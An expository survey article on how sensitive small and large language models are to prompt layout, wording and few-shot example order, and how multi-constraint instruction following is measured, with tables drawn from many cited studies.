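# Prompt sensitivity and multi-constraint instruction following in small and large language models

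## What do prompt sensitivity and multi-constraint instruction following mean?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, which may be a question, a request or a long document with a task attached. Prompt sensitivity is how much the model's answers or test scores change between prompts that mean the same thing. Multi-constraint instruction following is the ability to meet every requirement in a request that has several. Small language models, which can run on a laptop or a single graphics card, have a reputation for being more sensitive to prompts than large ones and worse at meeting several requirements at once.

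Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found an extreme case of prompt sensitivity. They gave Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B short passages and asked whether each one involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. One layout had a colon after the words "passage" and "answer". The other replaced each colon with a space and was otherwise identical. The model classified 4.3% of the passages correctly with the colons, which is worse than the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, and 82.6% without them. The effect was much smaller for most tasks, with a median gap of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst of ten layouts.

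Suppose someone asks for an advertisement for a used bicycle in exactly three sentences and under 40 words, with the word "gears" and no commas. A model replies: "This steel touring bike has carried one careful owner for six years. Its gears shift smoothly, and the brakes are new. Come and ride it this weekend." The advertisement reads well and meets three of the four requirements, but the comma after "smoothly" breaks the last one. Each requirement is a constraint, and these four are verifiable constraints because a short program can check them. "Keep the tone warm" is also a constraint, but a person or another model has to judge it.

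### Models and templates

A model's parameter count is the number of learned weights in it, so a 4B model has four billion. Models with fewer than about ten billion parameters count as small. Developers first train a model only to predict text. The result, called a base model, may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good responses. Google DeepMind, for instance, releases its Gemma 4 models in both base and instruction-tuned forms.

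Instruction tuning can greatly improve a small model. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested Llama3.2-1B on eleven datasets whose tasks were not in their tuning data. They scored responses with Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. The base model averaged 0.051. With four solved examples placed in the prompt before the question (few-shot examples), it reached 0.192. After ordinary instruction tuning, it reached 0.479 with no examples.

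A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which each test question is inserted. In the experiments by Sclar and colleagues, the prompt has an instruction, then the few-shot examples, then the new question with an empty slot for the answer. The examples and the question share one layout, so a colon in the template recurs in every example. The researchers kept the same examples in the same order each time, so only the layout could account for the differences they saw.

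### Measuring sensitivity

Take two invented models and test each on the same questions with five templates. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Template 5 | Mean | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 14.1 |

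Models A and B have the same mean score. The spread, a model's score with its best template minus its score with its worst, is 2 points for Model A and 40 for Model B. The standard deviation across prompts measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For Model B, the squared distances are 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, which average 200, so the standard deviation is 14.1.

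Which model is better depends on who writes the prompts. An engineer who can test all five templates and keep the best one would choose Model B, which scores 90% with its best template. A company whose customers write their own prompts can't choose the template, so it should compare the models' worst scores, which are 69% for Model A and 50% for Model B.

Spread depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring templates, so testing more templates can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that sampling twenty layouts instead of ten would increase spread by at least five points on about 17% of their tasks. This makes it hard to compare the spread from a study with five templates to that from a study with three hundred. Standard deviation uses every score and does not grow automatically with the number of templates.

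Scores for a whole test set can also hide most of what happens to individual questions. Suppose a model takes a four-question test under two templates. It gets only questions one and two right with the first template, and only three and four right with the second. Both templates score 50%, so the spread is zero, even though every answer changed between right and wrong. To measure these changes, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, take every pair of prompts for each question and find the share of pairs in which the model is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. If the model gets a question right under three of four prompts, three of the six pairs disagree, so the question scores 0.5. They then average over questions.

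*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) measures how much the whole-test view misses by comparing two gaps. The local gap is the best score minus the worst for each question, averaged over questions. The global gap is the ordinary spread, which averages each template's scores over questions before subtracting the worst from the best. The global gap can never exceed the local gap, and the fraction 1 − global/local is the part of the local gap that no fixed ranking of templates can explain. This fraction equals 1 in the four-question example. It averaged 54% across Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, all of which Sadrieh had tuned. It passed 70% on ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few templates were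 bad for nearly every question.

The worst-prompt score likewise has two versions. The first, used in the table, is the score of the single worst template. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the second, which takes the lowest score among eleven wordings of each request and averages those lows over all requests. An automated judge compared each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat had a 29.2% chance of winning on average, 9.4% with the worst wording of each request, and 54.9% with the best. The per-request version is harsher because the worst wording can differ from one request to the next, so the 9.4% may be lower than any single template's score.

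### Measuring obedience to constraints

Multi-constraint instruction following has two standard measures. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all individual constraints that the responses satisfy. The prompt-level pass rate is the share of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint. The bicycle advertisement satisfies three of its four constraints, so it counts as three passes out of four in the first rate and as a failure in the second.

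The constraint-level and prompt-level rates can differ widely. If a model answers ten requests with ten constraints each and misses exactly one constraint in every response, its constraint-level rate is 90% and its prompt-level rate is zero. If all ten misses fell in one response, both rates would be 90%. The gap depends on how the misses cluster as well as how many there are, and it tends to widen as requests get longer. It also appears in tests with requests of modest length. On IFEval, a test of verifiable constraints from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM 2 S met 55.8% of the constraints and fully satisfied 43.1% of the prompts.

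Some papers compute the more lenient rate differently. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which is about training models on multi-constraint requests, calculates the share of constraints met within each prompt and then averages those shares over prompts. If a model meets all nine constraints in one prompt and misses the only constraint in another, pooling all ten constraints gives 90% and averaging by prompt gives 50%. The two methods agree whenever every prompt has the same number of constraints.

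The prompt-level rate usually matters more to someone who has to use the output, because a form with one invalid field fails just as a form with five does. The constraint-level rate is more useful for diagnosis because it shows partial progress that the stricter rate misses.

### Solving, repeating and obeying

These measures concern three abilities that discussions of "reliability" often conflate: solving the task, giving the same answer when the wording changes, and obeying stated constraints. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. If it answers 112 to every phrasing of "what is 17 times 6?", it is consistent but wrong, because the product is 102. A biography can meet a 200-word requirement exactly and still be false. A model can also get every sum right under any wording while ignoring the instruction to reply with the number alone.

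Prompt sensitivity can be measured without knowing the correct answers. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) had models classify texts under thirty phrasings of the same instruction and measured how evenly the predictions spread across the classes. Sensitivity is 0 when every phrasing yields the same class and 1 when the predictions divide equally among all the classes. With a simple prompt, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a sensitivity of 0.127 on TREC, a set of questions to sort by the type of answer they call for, and 0.043 on a set of Web of Science records. The model was less sensitive on Web of Science even though it classified those texts less accurately, with an F1 score (from 0 to 1) of 0.627 against 0.848 on TREC.

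When a measure of sensitivity does use right and wrong answers, it depends partly on the model's accuracy. If a model gets a question right under a share *p* of the templates, the variance of its score on that question is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and largest when it succeeds half the time. A model that improves from very low to middling accuracy will therefore look more sensitive, and one that improves from good to nearly perfect will look less sensitive. Sadrieh partly corrects for this by counting only questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template, so that consistent failure isn't counted as robustness. The correction doesn't help at high accuracy, because a large model close to full marks has little room to vary, regardless of how it would behave on harder questions.

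### What else changes with size

If a 4B model proves more prompt-sensitive than the best commercial system, the comparison cannot show that its size is the reason. The commercial system's size is probably a secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes the most capable systems as also the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding parameter counts and dataset sizes. The two models will also differ in their training data, in what their developers did after the first stage of training, and perhaps in how much reasoning each writes before it responds.

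Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, because the models share a developer, a general design and much of their training data. But developers rarely train a family as an experiment on size. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google trained the 27B model of its Gemma 3 family on 14 trillion tokens (word pieces), the 12B on 12 trillion, the 4B on 4 trillion and the 1B on 2 trillion. The largest model was therefore trained on seven times as much text as the smallest, but only about a quarter as much per parameter. If the 1B model turns out to be brittle, its size, its smaller amount of training text, or both could explain it.

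Alibaba's Qwen3 family presents a different complication, because its larger and smaller models were trained differently. All of them, from 0.6B to 235B, went through a first stage of more than 30 trillion tokens (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*). The flagships then went through four further stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The smaller models learned mainly by distillation, in which a model trains to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Among the dense models, which use all their weights for every token, those up to 14B belong to the smaller group and the 32B model is a flagship. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B therefore compares two training recipes as well as two sizes. Comparing 0.6B with 14B avoids this problem, but if the results showed no difference, it could be because size does not matter or because both models learned the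 same steadiness from the same teachers.

Researchers can avoid some of this by starting from base models and doing the instruction tuning themselves, as Sadrieh and Štefánik did with two sizes from each of two families. But they updated all the weights of the 0.6B and 1B models, while for the 8B models they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Their comparison of sizes is therefore partly a comparison of tuning methods.

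"Size" has also become ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token and so has two parameter counts, total and active. The largest Qwen3 model has 235B total parameters and 22B active. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Wieting and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from 2.3B to 31B that includes both dense and mixture-of-experts designs, so the ambiguity also affects current small and mid-sized models.

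Thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes out reasoning before its response, can change results without any change to the weights. Qwen3 models are built to run with thinking on or off. To turn it off, the software puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, so the model goes straight to its response (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 512 tokens per response, Qwen3.5-27B solved 95.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test with thinking off and 18.4% with thinking on. The score was lower with thinking on because 99.3% of the responses reached the limit before they were finished. Someone who compared a small model with thinking off to this one with thinking on, under the same limit, could easily conclude that the small model was better at mathematics.

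### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that larger models are less sensitive to rewording and follow more constraints at once because they have more parameters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) write in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that practitioners commonly assume robustness grows with size. Zhuo and colleagues report this as a finding and offer a possible reason, which is that the models they tested were less sensitive when they assigned a higher probability to the right answer. If larger models are confident in more of their answers, a change in prompt layout will alter fewer of them. However, three Qwen1.5 chat models in the same paper, ranging from 7B to 72B parameters, were about equally sensitive.

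The rival hypothesis is that robustness comes from training. A model responds consistently to reworded prompts because its training included many phrasings of the same task, and it follows constraints because its training rewarded following them. For example, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a reward when a program confirms that a response meets the requirement. If this hypothesis is right, large models look better mostly because developers spend more on training them.

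If parameter count matters most, larger models trained with the same recipe should have smaller spread and higher prompt-level pass rates, and a small model given special training should still fall short of a large one given the same training. If training matters most, two models of equal size with different recipes should differ widely, and a well-trained small model should match or beat a larger one that lacked the relevant training. The answer may also differ between the two weaknesses, since a model whose performance is unaffected by a stray colon in the prompt may still use commas when told not to.

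## Do formatting and wording move small models more than large ones?

Reviews of the evidence disagree about whether larger models in a family are less sensitive to their prompts. Sadrieh reads earlier studies as showing that scale raises average scores but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, cites ProSA as evidence that larger models are comparatively robust. They disagree partly because some studies alter only the layout of a prompt, some reword it, and some add instructions that change what the model should do.

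### FormatSpread

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a method for studying layout alone. It generates variants of a task's original prompt template that differ only in punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering, then estimates the gap between the best and worst scores.

The templates come from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a layout from parts. The smallest part is a field, which consists of a label (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. The grammar joins fields with a divider such as a line break, a comma or a pair of vertical bars. If the task has answer options, the grammar also sets how to number them (1, A, a or Roman numerals) and how to enclose each number, as in "(A)" or "[A]".

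Two templates count as equivalent when they have the same fields in the same arrangement and labels with the same wording. Changing "Passage" and "Answer" to "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" therefore produces an equivalent template, but changing "Passage" to "Text" does not, because a new word might change the meaning. Further rules exclude layouts that hardly anyone would write, such as one with a line break between each label and its text but none between the fields. If the option numbers change from A and B to I and II, the instruction at the top of the prompt changes to match.

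The next step is to test a random sample of equivalent templates. Sclar and colleagues drew ten per task for most of their comparisons and 320 per task for the two models that were most expensive to run. Testing 320 templates on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs of the model for a single task, so FormatSpread uses fewer runs and divides them unevenly among the templates. It tracks each template's estimated accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. To find the best template, it draws a plausible accuracy for each one, tries a small batch of new questions on the template with the highest draw, updates the estimate and repeats. Templates that do badly soon stop receiving questions. Half the runs go to this search and half to a matching search for the worst template. In trials with 320 templates and 51,200 runs, this procedure, known as Thompson sampling, came within one point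 of the true spread, compared with four points when the questions were divided evenly.

The researchers applied FormatSpread to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested LLaMA-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They highlighted a spread of up to 76 percentage points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Some of their other experiments found larger spreads, including the stereotype task, where a change of two colons lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score by 78 points. Most tasks had far smaller spreads, but a fifth had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

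LLaMA-2-70B was also sensitive to the choice of template. With one example in the prompt, it had a median spread of 17.1 points over 320 templates and a maximum of 87.6. The median was much higher than the 7.5 points from ten templates, but this doesn't show that the 70B model was more sensitive than the 7B, because testing more templates widens spread and the researchers had compressed the 70B model to four bits per weight. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2 over the same number of templates, even though the researchers scored it by exact text match, which usually gives wider spreads. Its developer has not disclosed its size, so its smaller spread is little evidence about the effect of parameter count.

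Neither more examples nor instruction tuning removed the spread. On LLaMA-2-70B, the most sensitive quarter of tasks had spreads of at least 29.2 points with one example and at least 31 points with five. Falcon-7B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned, also had a substantial spread.

Layout could even decide which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one template, Sclar and colleagues estimated a 14% chance that a different template would put the other model ahead by at least two points. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. The researchers also found no template that suited every model. If one template beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

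### Rewording the instruction

FormatSpread changes a prompt's formatting but not its wording, which people also vary when they write prompts. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied rewording in *State of What Art?*, using 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test runs. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an average of more than 200 versions of each task's instruction, then checked these by hand and discarded the faulty ones. For the other 14, they used human-written paraphrases. Sixteen of the models were open and instruction-tuned, with 80M to 15B parameters. The other four were OpenAI models, tested on a smaller scale.

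The study used Kendall's W to measure whether a ranking of models survives a change of wording. W is 1 if every version of the instruction ranks the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings show no agreement. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. For 15 of the 25 tasks, the researchers found two valid wordings whose rankings disagreed more than they agreed. On one reasoning task, the 11B model T0pp ranked first of eleven models with one wording and ninth with another.

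The study also allows a comparison by size, because it includes five models from Google's Flan-T5 family. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction moved their average scores by these amounts:

| Flan-T5 model | Change from "excludes" to "lacks" | Average size of change over 22 common edits |
|---|---|---|
| 80M | +12 points | 5.0 points |
| 250M | −4 points | 2.6 points |
| 780M | −28 points | 6.2 points |
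| 3B | +46 points | 8.7 points |
| 11B | −1 point | 2.6 points |

The last column gives the average size of the changes that Mizrahi and colleagues list for 22 small edits, whether each edit helped or hurt. The average was largest for the 3B model, and it was no smaller for the 11B model than for a model with about a fortieth of its parameters. Replacing "contain" with "have" raised the 11B model's accuracy at writing a word without a given letter from 62% to 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was no less sensitive to small edits in the smaller test. Putting quotation marks around two words raised its accuracy at picking the longer one from 4% to 70%.

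Cao and colleagues reworded individual user requests, such as a request for a story about a particular character, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues reworded an instruction that they applied to a whole set of questions. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people revised them until they were fluent and kept the original meaning. Each score below is the percent chance that a model's response beats GPT-4 Turbo's, with the worst and best wording chosen separately for each request.

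| Model | Mean | Worst | Best | Standard deviation | Share of maximum possible deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 | 38% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 | 34% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 11.8 | 33% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 19.1 | 41% |

The standard deviation of scores across prompt wordings rose from 13.3 points in the 7B Llama model to 15.6 in the 70B, where the best and worst wordings scored 45.5 points apart. Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling up improves average performance but not robustness.

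Part of the rise comes from higher average scores, which leave more room to vary. If a model's mean chance of winning is *p*, the standard deviation cannot exceed the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 39.6 points for the 7B Llama model and 45.5 for the 70B. The last column shows each observed deviation divided by this limit. By this measure, the 7B and 70B Llama models are equally sensitive, while the larger Gemma model is still more sensitive than the smaller one. The correction weakens the case that size makes models more sensitive, but doesn't suggest that it makes them less so.

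The same wording was the worst for all three sizes of Llama model on only about 2% of requests. Someone who finds a bad prompt on a small model therefore can't assume that it will also be bad on a large one, or that a prompt tuned on the small model will suit the large one. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives a similar example from newer models. Changing word forms in the prompt improved summarisation by 23.6% in Cohere's large model Command R+, but cut performance by 16.4% in Llama 3 8B and 16.1% in Gemma 7B.

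### Newer comparisons within families

Some of the cleanest recent comparisons come from vision-language models, which take an image along with the text. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested 48 layouts for the answer options, combining four ways of numbering them, four ways of marking off the number and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for a particular position could not explain the results.

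On V\*Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution images, the two open families showed opposite trends with size. In Qwen2.5-VL, the deviation fell from 7.1 points at 7B to 2.6 at 32B. (The lowest and highest scores listed for the 7B model are 9.1 points apart, which makes the fall steeper.) In Gemma 3, it rose from 3.9 points at 4B to 5.9 at 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nano and mini each had a deviation of 4.2 points.

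Differences in accuracy may explain some of this. Gemma 3 averaged 34% at 4B and 45% at 27B, so the larger model's scores had more room to vary. Qwen2.5-VL's average rose from 77% to 81% with size, which left slightly less room, but that change is too small to account for the threefold drop in its spread.

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested ten vision-language models with 61 prompts. They compared each model's accuracy on the simplest prompt with its average over the full set, after dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the scores. The InternVL2.5 family provides three sizes:

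| Model | MMStar (single images) | MMMU-Pro (several images) | MVBench (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0 → 43.6 | 36.6 → 33.1 | 60.6 → 58.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5 → 61.6 | 49.5 → 47.8 | 68.3 → 68.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5 → 67.2 | 59.3 → 57.9 | 70.8 → 71.3 |

The 1B model lost the most on all three tests, with a drop of 6.4 points on MMStar. The 8B and 38B models were about alike. This is some of the better evidence that very small models are more fragile, but it measures only the average change in score from the simplest prompt. A model that gained on half the prompts and lost on the other half could show almost no average change despite being sensitive to the prompt.

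The broadest recent evidence that larger text-only models are less sensitive to prompts comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who examined 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They split a model's log-odds of giving the right answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, instead of checking whether the answer changed. To estimate these contributions, they masked words and measured how the log-odds changed. In "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", for instance, "lay" and "eggs" make a joint contribution beyond what each adds alone.

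Sensitivity is how much these contributions change when the template changes. For each important combination, the researchers divide the change by the average size of the contribution under the two templates. In one of their examples, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" from 0.62 to 0.61, a relative change of about 0.03. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Because the sign flipped, the relative change was 2, the highest possible value.

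Qin and colleagues found that models with more parameters were less sensitive to prompts, as were dense models and instruction-tuned models. Sensitivity was also lower when prompts included few-shot examples. Greater size mainly made the contributions of small groups of words more stable, though these were already more stable than the contributions of large groups, which changed little in stability.

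It is unclear what this means for users. In the case studies, 60% to 80% of the important contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. A larger model could therefore be more stable internally while its answers change as often as before, or the reverse. The result fits the hypothesis that parameters matter, but it isn't enough to settle questions about scores.

Model size may also affect which part of the prompt matters most. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured how far a change to the prompt moves a model's internal representation of it. In Qwen1.5 models with 0.5B and 1.8B parameters, changes late in the prompt had more effect than earlier ones. At 4B the order reversed. Llama 3.2 showed a weaker version of the same shift between 1B and 3B, but the older GPT-2 and Pythia families did not. A study that edits only the end of each prompt might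 therefore make small models seem more sensitive than a study that edits the beginning would. In most cases, typing errors moved the representation more than paraphrases did.

### Prompts that change the task

In *Promptception*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro varied more across the 61 prompts than the open models did, which Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute to closer attention to instructions. But a fair test of sensitivity needs prompts that ask for the same thing, and many of these do not quite do that. One tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, and another mentions a 25% chance that option A is correct. A model that follows the careless-student prompt should score lower, so with prompts like these, better instruction following can show up as greater sensitivity.

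The same problem affects a result from Hakim (2026), *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, that has circulated under the phrase "when bigger models perform worse". Hakim tested 31 models from 0.5B to 405B on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which models of up to 10B did better on average than the largest ones. He then gave seven models those 115 problems again, with an instruction to keep the response under 50 words for mathematics or 10 words for reading comprehension. The four large models, from 32B to 405B, rose from 40.2% to 66.5% accuracy. The three small ones, of 2B to 3B, fell by 3.1 points.

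Hakim argues that large models introduce errors by writing too much. On these problems they wrote 59% more text than small models, and the brevity instruction cut their typical response from 197 tokens to 78. With that instruction, the small models' 13.1-point lead on the selected GSM8K mathematics problems became a 7.7-point lead for the large models. But brevity does not always help, since the gap barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

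The contrast between 26.3 points and 3.1 points overstates how differently large and small models react to prompts in general. Hakim selected the problems because large models did badly on them. Some of those failures will have been accidents of the original prompt, so almost any new prompt gives the large models another chance on problems where their scores had little room to fall. The small models started at 84.4%, so their scores had more room to fall and less to rise. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they showed a stronger tendency to overelaborate, and he describes the resulting estimate as an upper bound. An instruction to be brief is also a new constraint, so a large reaction to it isn't a failure of robustness. The experiment does establish that a single standard prompt can put large models at a disadvantage on some problems, which matters when comparing model sizes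 with one template.

### Frontier models in 2026

Tests of the strongest closed models can't isolate the effect of size, but they can show whether these models are still sensitive to wording. In late 2026, that depends on the task.

*AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine a creature from another planet and scores how far its structure departs from the familiar. Its authors replaced the standard prompt with five rewordings and collected ten responses to each from every model. These are mean scores for four of the models:

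| Wording | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.26 | 3.07 | 2.16 | 3.20 |
| A | 6.57 | 4.10 | 3.43 | 5.40 |
| B | 3.80 | 2.53 | 2.00 | 3.80 |
| C | 4.50 | 5.07 | 2.27 | 5.07 |
| D | 3.97 | 2.13 | 2.97 | 4.10 |
| E | 3.93 | 4.27 | 1.80 | 4.13 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks last of the four with wording D and first with wording E. Its score with wording C is more than twice its score with D. Some of this variation must be chance, because ten creative responses to the same prompt will differ from one another. Wording C also mentions that the creature evolved on its planet, which might prompt a model to think about the environment, so the rewordings are not perfectly neutral. Still, a person could easily use any of these wordings without expecting a different kind of answer.

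*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording prompts had no statistically reliable effect on any of the four models it tested. It measured how often they put the subject of a decision first when protection conflicts with other consequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts once, and two other models checked that each new version kept the meaning and constraints while substantially changing the wording. The comparison covered the 262 matched prompts.

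The two results are compatible. A request for an imaginary creature has so few constraints that changing a single word can lead to a very different response, while a choice between stated options allows less variation. The second result is also an average over many prompts, which can hide opposite changes on individual prompts. The stated conclusion covers only the rewordings tested.

### What survives across families

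The table below compares models within the same family, with the smallest model first. Values are in percentage points unless noted. The rows use different measures, so only the direction within each row is meaningful.

| Family | Sizes | Change to the prompt | Measure | Direction with size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Layout | Spread | Still large at every size | Sclar and colleagues |
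| Flan-T5 | 80M to 11B | 22 small edits | Average change: 5.0, 2.6, 6.2, 8.7, 2.6 | No trend | Mizrahi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | Reworded requests | Standard deviation: 13.3, 16.3, 15.6 | Up, or flat after allowing for the mean score | Cao and colleagues |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2B, 7B | Reworded requests | Standard deviation: 11.8, 19.1 | Up | Cao and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5 chat | 7B to 72B | Several prompts per question | Share of prompt pairs that disagree | About flat | Zhuo and colleagues |
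| InternVL2.5 | 1B, 8B, 38B | 61 prompts, some not neutral | Loss from simplest prompt on MMStar: 6.4, 0.9, 1.3 | Down from 1B to 8B, then flat | Ismithdeen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B, 32B | 48 option layouts | Highest minus lowest score: 9.1, 2.7 | Down | Rosenthal and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | 48 option layouts | Highest minus lowest score: 3.9, 5.9 | Up | Rosenthal and colleagues |
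| GPT-5.2 | nano, mini (sizes undisclosed) | 48 option layouts | Highest minus lowest score: 4.2, 4.2 | Flat | Rosenthal and colleagues |

Above a few billion parameters, larger models are not consistently less sensitive. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 cover similar size ranges and were tested on the same questions in the same 48 layouts, yet sensitivity fell with size in one family and rose in the other, so the difference must come from something other than parameter count.

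It is more plausible that models of about 1B or less are especially fragile, but the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from InternVL2.5-1B, and the two smallest Flan-T5 models contradict it, since both moved less than the 3B model.

In every family for which the studies give worst-case scores, the largest model's worst score was higher than the smallest model's. Gemma 3 27B's scores varied more than the 4B model's, but its lowest (41.8%) was still above the 4B model's highest (36.3%). Prompt choice can still matter, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B outscored the 32B model with 7 of the 48 layouts. For someone who can't control the prompt, a larger model is usually the safer choice because its average score is higher, even when its scores vary just as much.

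## Do larger models care less about the order of few-shot examples?

The order of few-shot examples is usually irrelevant to the task. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders, and eight in 40,320. Among the models researchers tested in 2021, the largest was often much less sensitive to order than the rest. In newer model families, the advantage of size is smaller and less consistent.

### Twenty-four orders of four examples

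In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-2, at four sizes from 0.1B to 1.5B parameters, and GPT-3, at 2.7B and 175B. They took four labelled sentences from SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, and put them before each test sentence in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

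The researchers then extended the test to eleven classification datasets, using 24 orders of each of five sets of examples. The 175B model was expensive to run, so they tested it on only 12 orders of each of two sets. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation for SST-2 and for Subj, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The last column gives the average standard deviation over all eleven datasets.

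| Model | SST-2 | Subj | Average deviation, eleven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 ± 13.2 | 54.4 ± 7.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 ± 10.3 | 56.4 ± 9.1 | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 | 2.4 |

Sensitivity to example order rises with model size up to 0.8B parameters and then falls. The smallest model appears insensitive on Subj only because it is close to guessing with any order. GPT-3 2.7B is also close to guessing on Subj, so the 175B model appears more sensitive by comparison. Across all eleven datasets, though, the 175B model's average deviation was well under half that of the 2.7B model.

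Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5B model and 51.6% on the 0.8B. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for GPT-3 2.7B and 175B were almost uncorrelated (0.05). No sequence of labels (positive, positive, negative, negative, for instance) worked well across models either. Adding examples did not reliably reduce the variation between orders in the GPT-2 models.

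Under most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every test sentence the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to pick better orders without any extra labelled data. They had the model generate new inputs by continuing the prompt, classified those inputs under each order, and kept the four orders whose predictions were most evenly divided among the labels. This improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms. For GPT-2 0.8B on SST-2, it raised mean accuracy from 74.5% to 84.8% and cut the deviation from 10.3 points to 4.1.

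### Label biases and calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified three biases, mainly in GPT-3 2.7B, that may explain why the order of examples can push a model towards one label. It also found that reordering four examples could move that model's accuracy on SST-2 from 54.3% to 93.4%.

Majority label bias is the tendency to repeat the most frequent answer among the examples. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.

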